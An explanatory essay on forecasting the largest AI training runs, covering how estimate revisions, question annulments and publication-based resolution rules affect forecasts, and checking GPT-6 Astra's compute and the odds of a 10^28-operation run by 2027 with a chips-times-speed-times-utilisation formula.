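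Revisions can lower the largest *estimate* of training compute, even though the actual compute of the largest run to date can't fall. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates and warns that the values for recent months may change. A forecaster who expects such revisions can coherently give a later date a lower probability than an earlier one, if the question is about what the database shows on each date.

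In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), 32 forecasters gave a 90% chance that the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025 without stating a reason on the question's page. The date suggests that it did so because President Trump had that day revoked the 2023 executive order requiring companies to report models above 10²⁶ operations to the government. The revocation removed the obvious way for officials to make such a finding.

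Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶, came out the following month. The event therefore happened well before the deadline, but the question about it had no answer. Counting the 90% forecast as either a success or a failure would be wrong.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative handles late information more carefully. It accepts developers' statements, or Epoch AI's estimates if there are none, and dates a crossing by the model's publication. If a model published before the question opened on 17 September 2025 turns out to have used 10²⁷ operations in training, the question is void.

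As with other questions that may be annulled, a forecast here applies only if the question stands. Suppose that at the opening a forecaster saw a 5% chance of such a discovery, a 76% chance that only a later model would cross, and a 19% chance of neither. The right answer was then 76/95, or 80%. If the question had no annulment clause and asked whether any model would have crossed by the deadline, the right answer would have been 76% plus 5%, or 81%. The two answers are close here, but the gap grows with the chance of a hidden crossing.

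Dating the crossing by publication can also lead forecasters to report a lower probability than they believe. The administrators will not score any forecast made after the publication date of the model that settles the question. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster sees a 40% chance that Epoch AI will eventually put GPT-6 Astra at or above 10²⁷ and, if it doesn't, a 60% chance that another model will cross in time. The total chance of a yes is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60, or 76%. But if Astra settles the question, the December forecast won't be scored, because it came after Astra's publication. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore 60%, the chance of a yes if Astra doesn't settle the question. A reader who took that number as the chance that somebody trains such a model by June would be 16 points too low.

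Astra may not have been the first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* called Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's "Spud" plausibly the first models big enough to use 10²⁷ operations. That claim is about the models' size, and nobody outside the companies can confirm how much compute they used.

### Checking the inputs

A run also needs hardware and time, which outsiders can often estimate separately:

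operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI assumes 20–60% in its projections, based on past runs.

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the length of the run as 90 to 120 days. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. With 40% utilisation for 100 days, the total is

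100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.6 × 10²⁶.

This is close to the published estimate of almost 10²⁷, though that estimate may be based on the same inputs. We can't tell from these inputs whether Astra crossed 10²⁷, because the total is 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 20% utilisation for 90 days and 1.6 × 10²⁷ at 60% for 120 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run could raise the total further.

An earlier rule of thumb gives a similar answer. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips. The standard chip at the time was the H100, which has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Astra's chips matched about 250,000 H100s in peak speed.

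The same formula can test a forecast. If a set of input values would together produce exactly some level of compute, the largest run can exceed that level only if at least one of its inputs exceeds its value in the set. The forecast probability of exceeding the level can therefore be no higher than the sum of the probabilities that each input exceeds its value.

Take 10²⁸. Nvidia's chief executive expects 400,000 chips for OpenAI's next model, which at Astra's speed per chip would have a combined peak of 10²¹ operations a second. At 60% utilisation, they would need 193 days to reach 10²⁸. Suppose a forecaster thinks about the largest run released by the end of 2027 and gives

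- a 10% chance that its chips have a combined peak above 10²¹;
- a 2% chance that its utilisation is above 60%;
- a 5% chance that it lasts more than 193 days.

The chance of a run above 10²⁸ by then is at most 17%. If the forecaster says 30%, at least one of the four numbers has to change. A forecaster who keeps the 30% will probably have to expect more chips. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and even nine months on those 400,000 chips at 60% utilisation would produce only about 1.4 × 10²⁸.

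Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations each, that is about 4.7 × 10²⁷ a month, enough for a run of 10²⁸ in a little over two months. A run that started there at the end of 2027 would therefore finish in 2028, which fits Kumar and Manning's forecast of at most a 5% chance of a run that size by the end of 2027 and at least 50% a year later.
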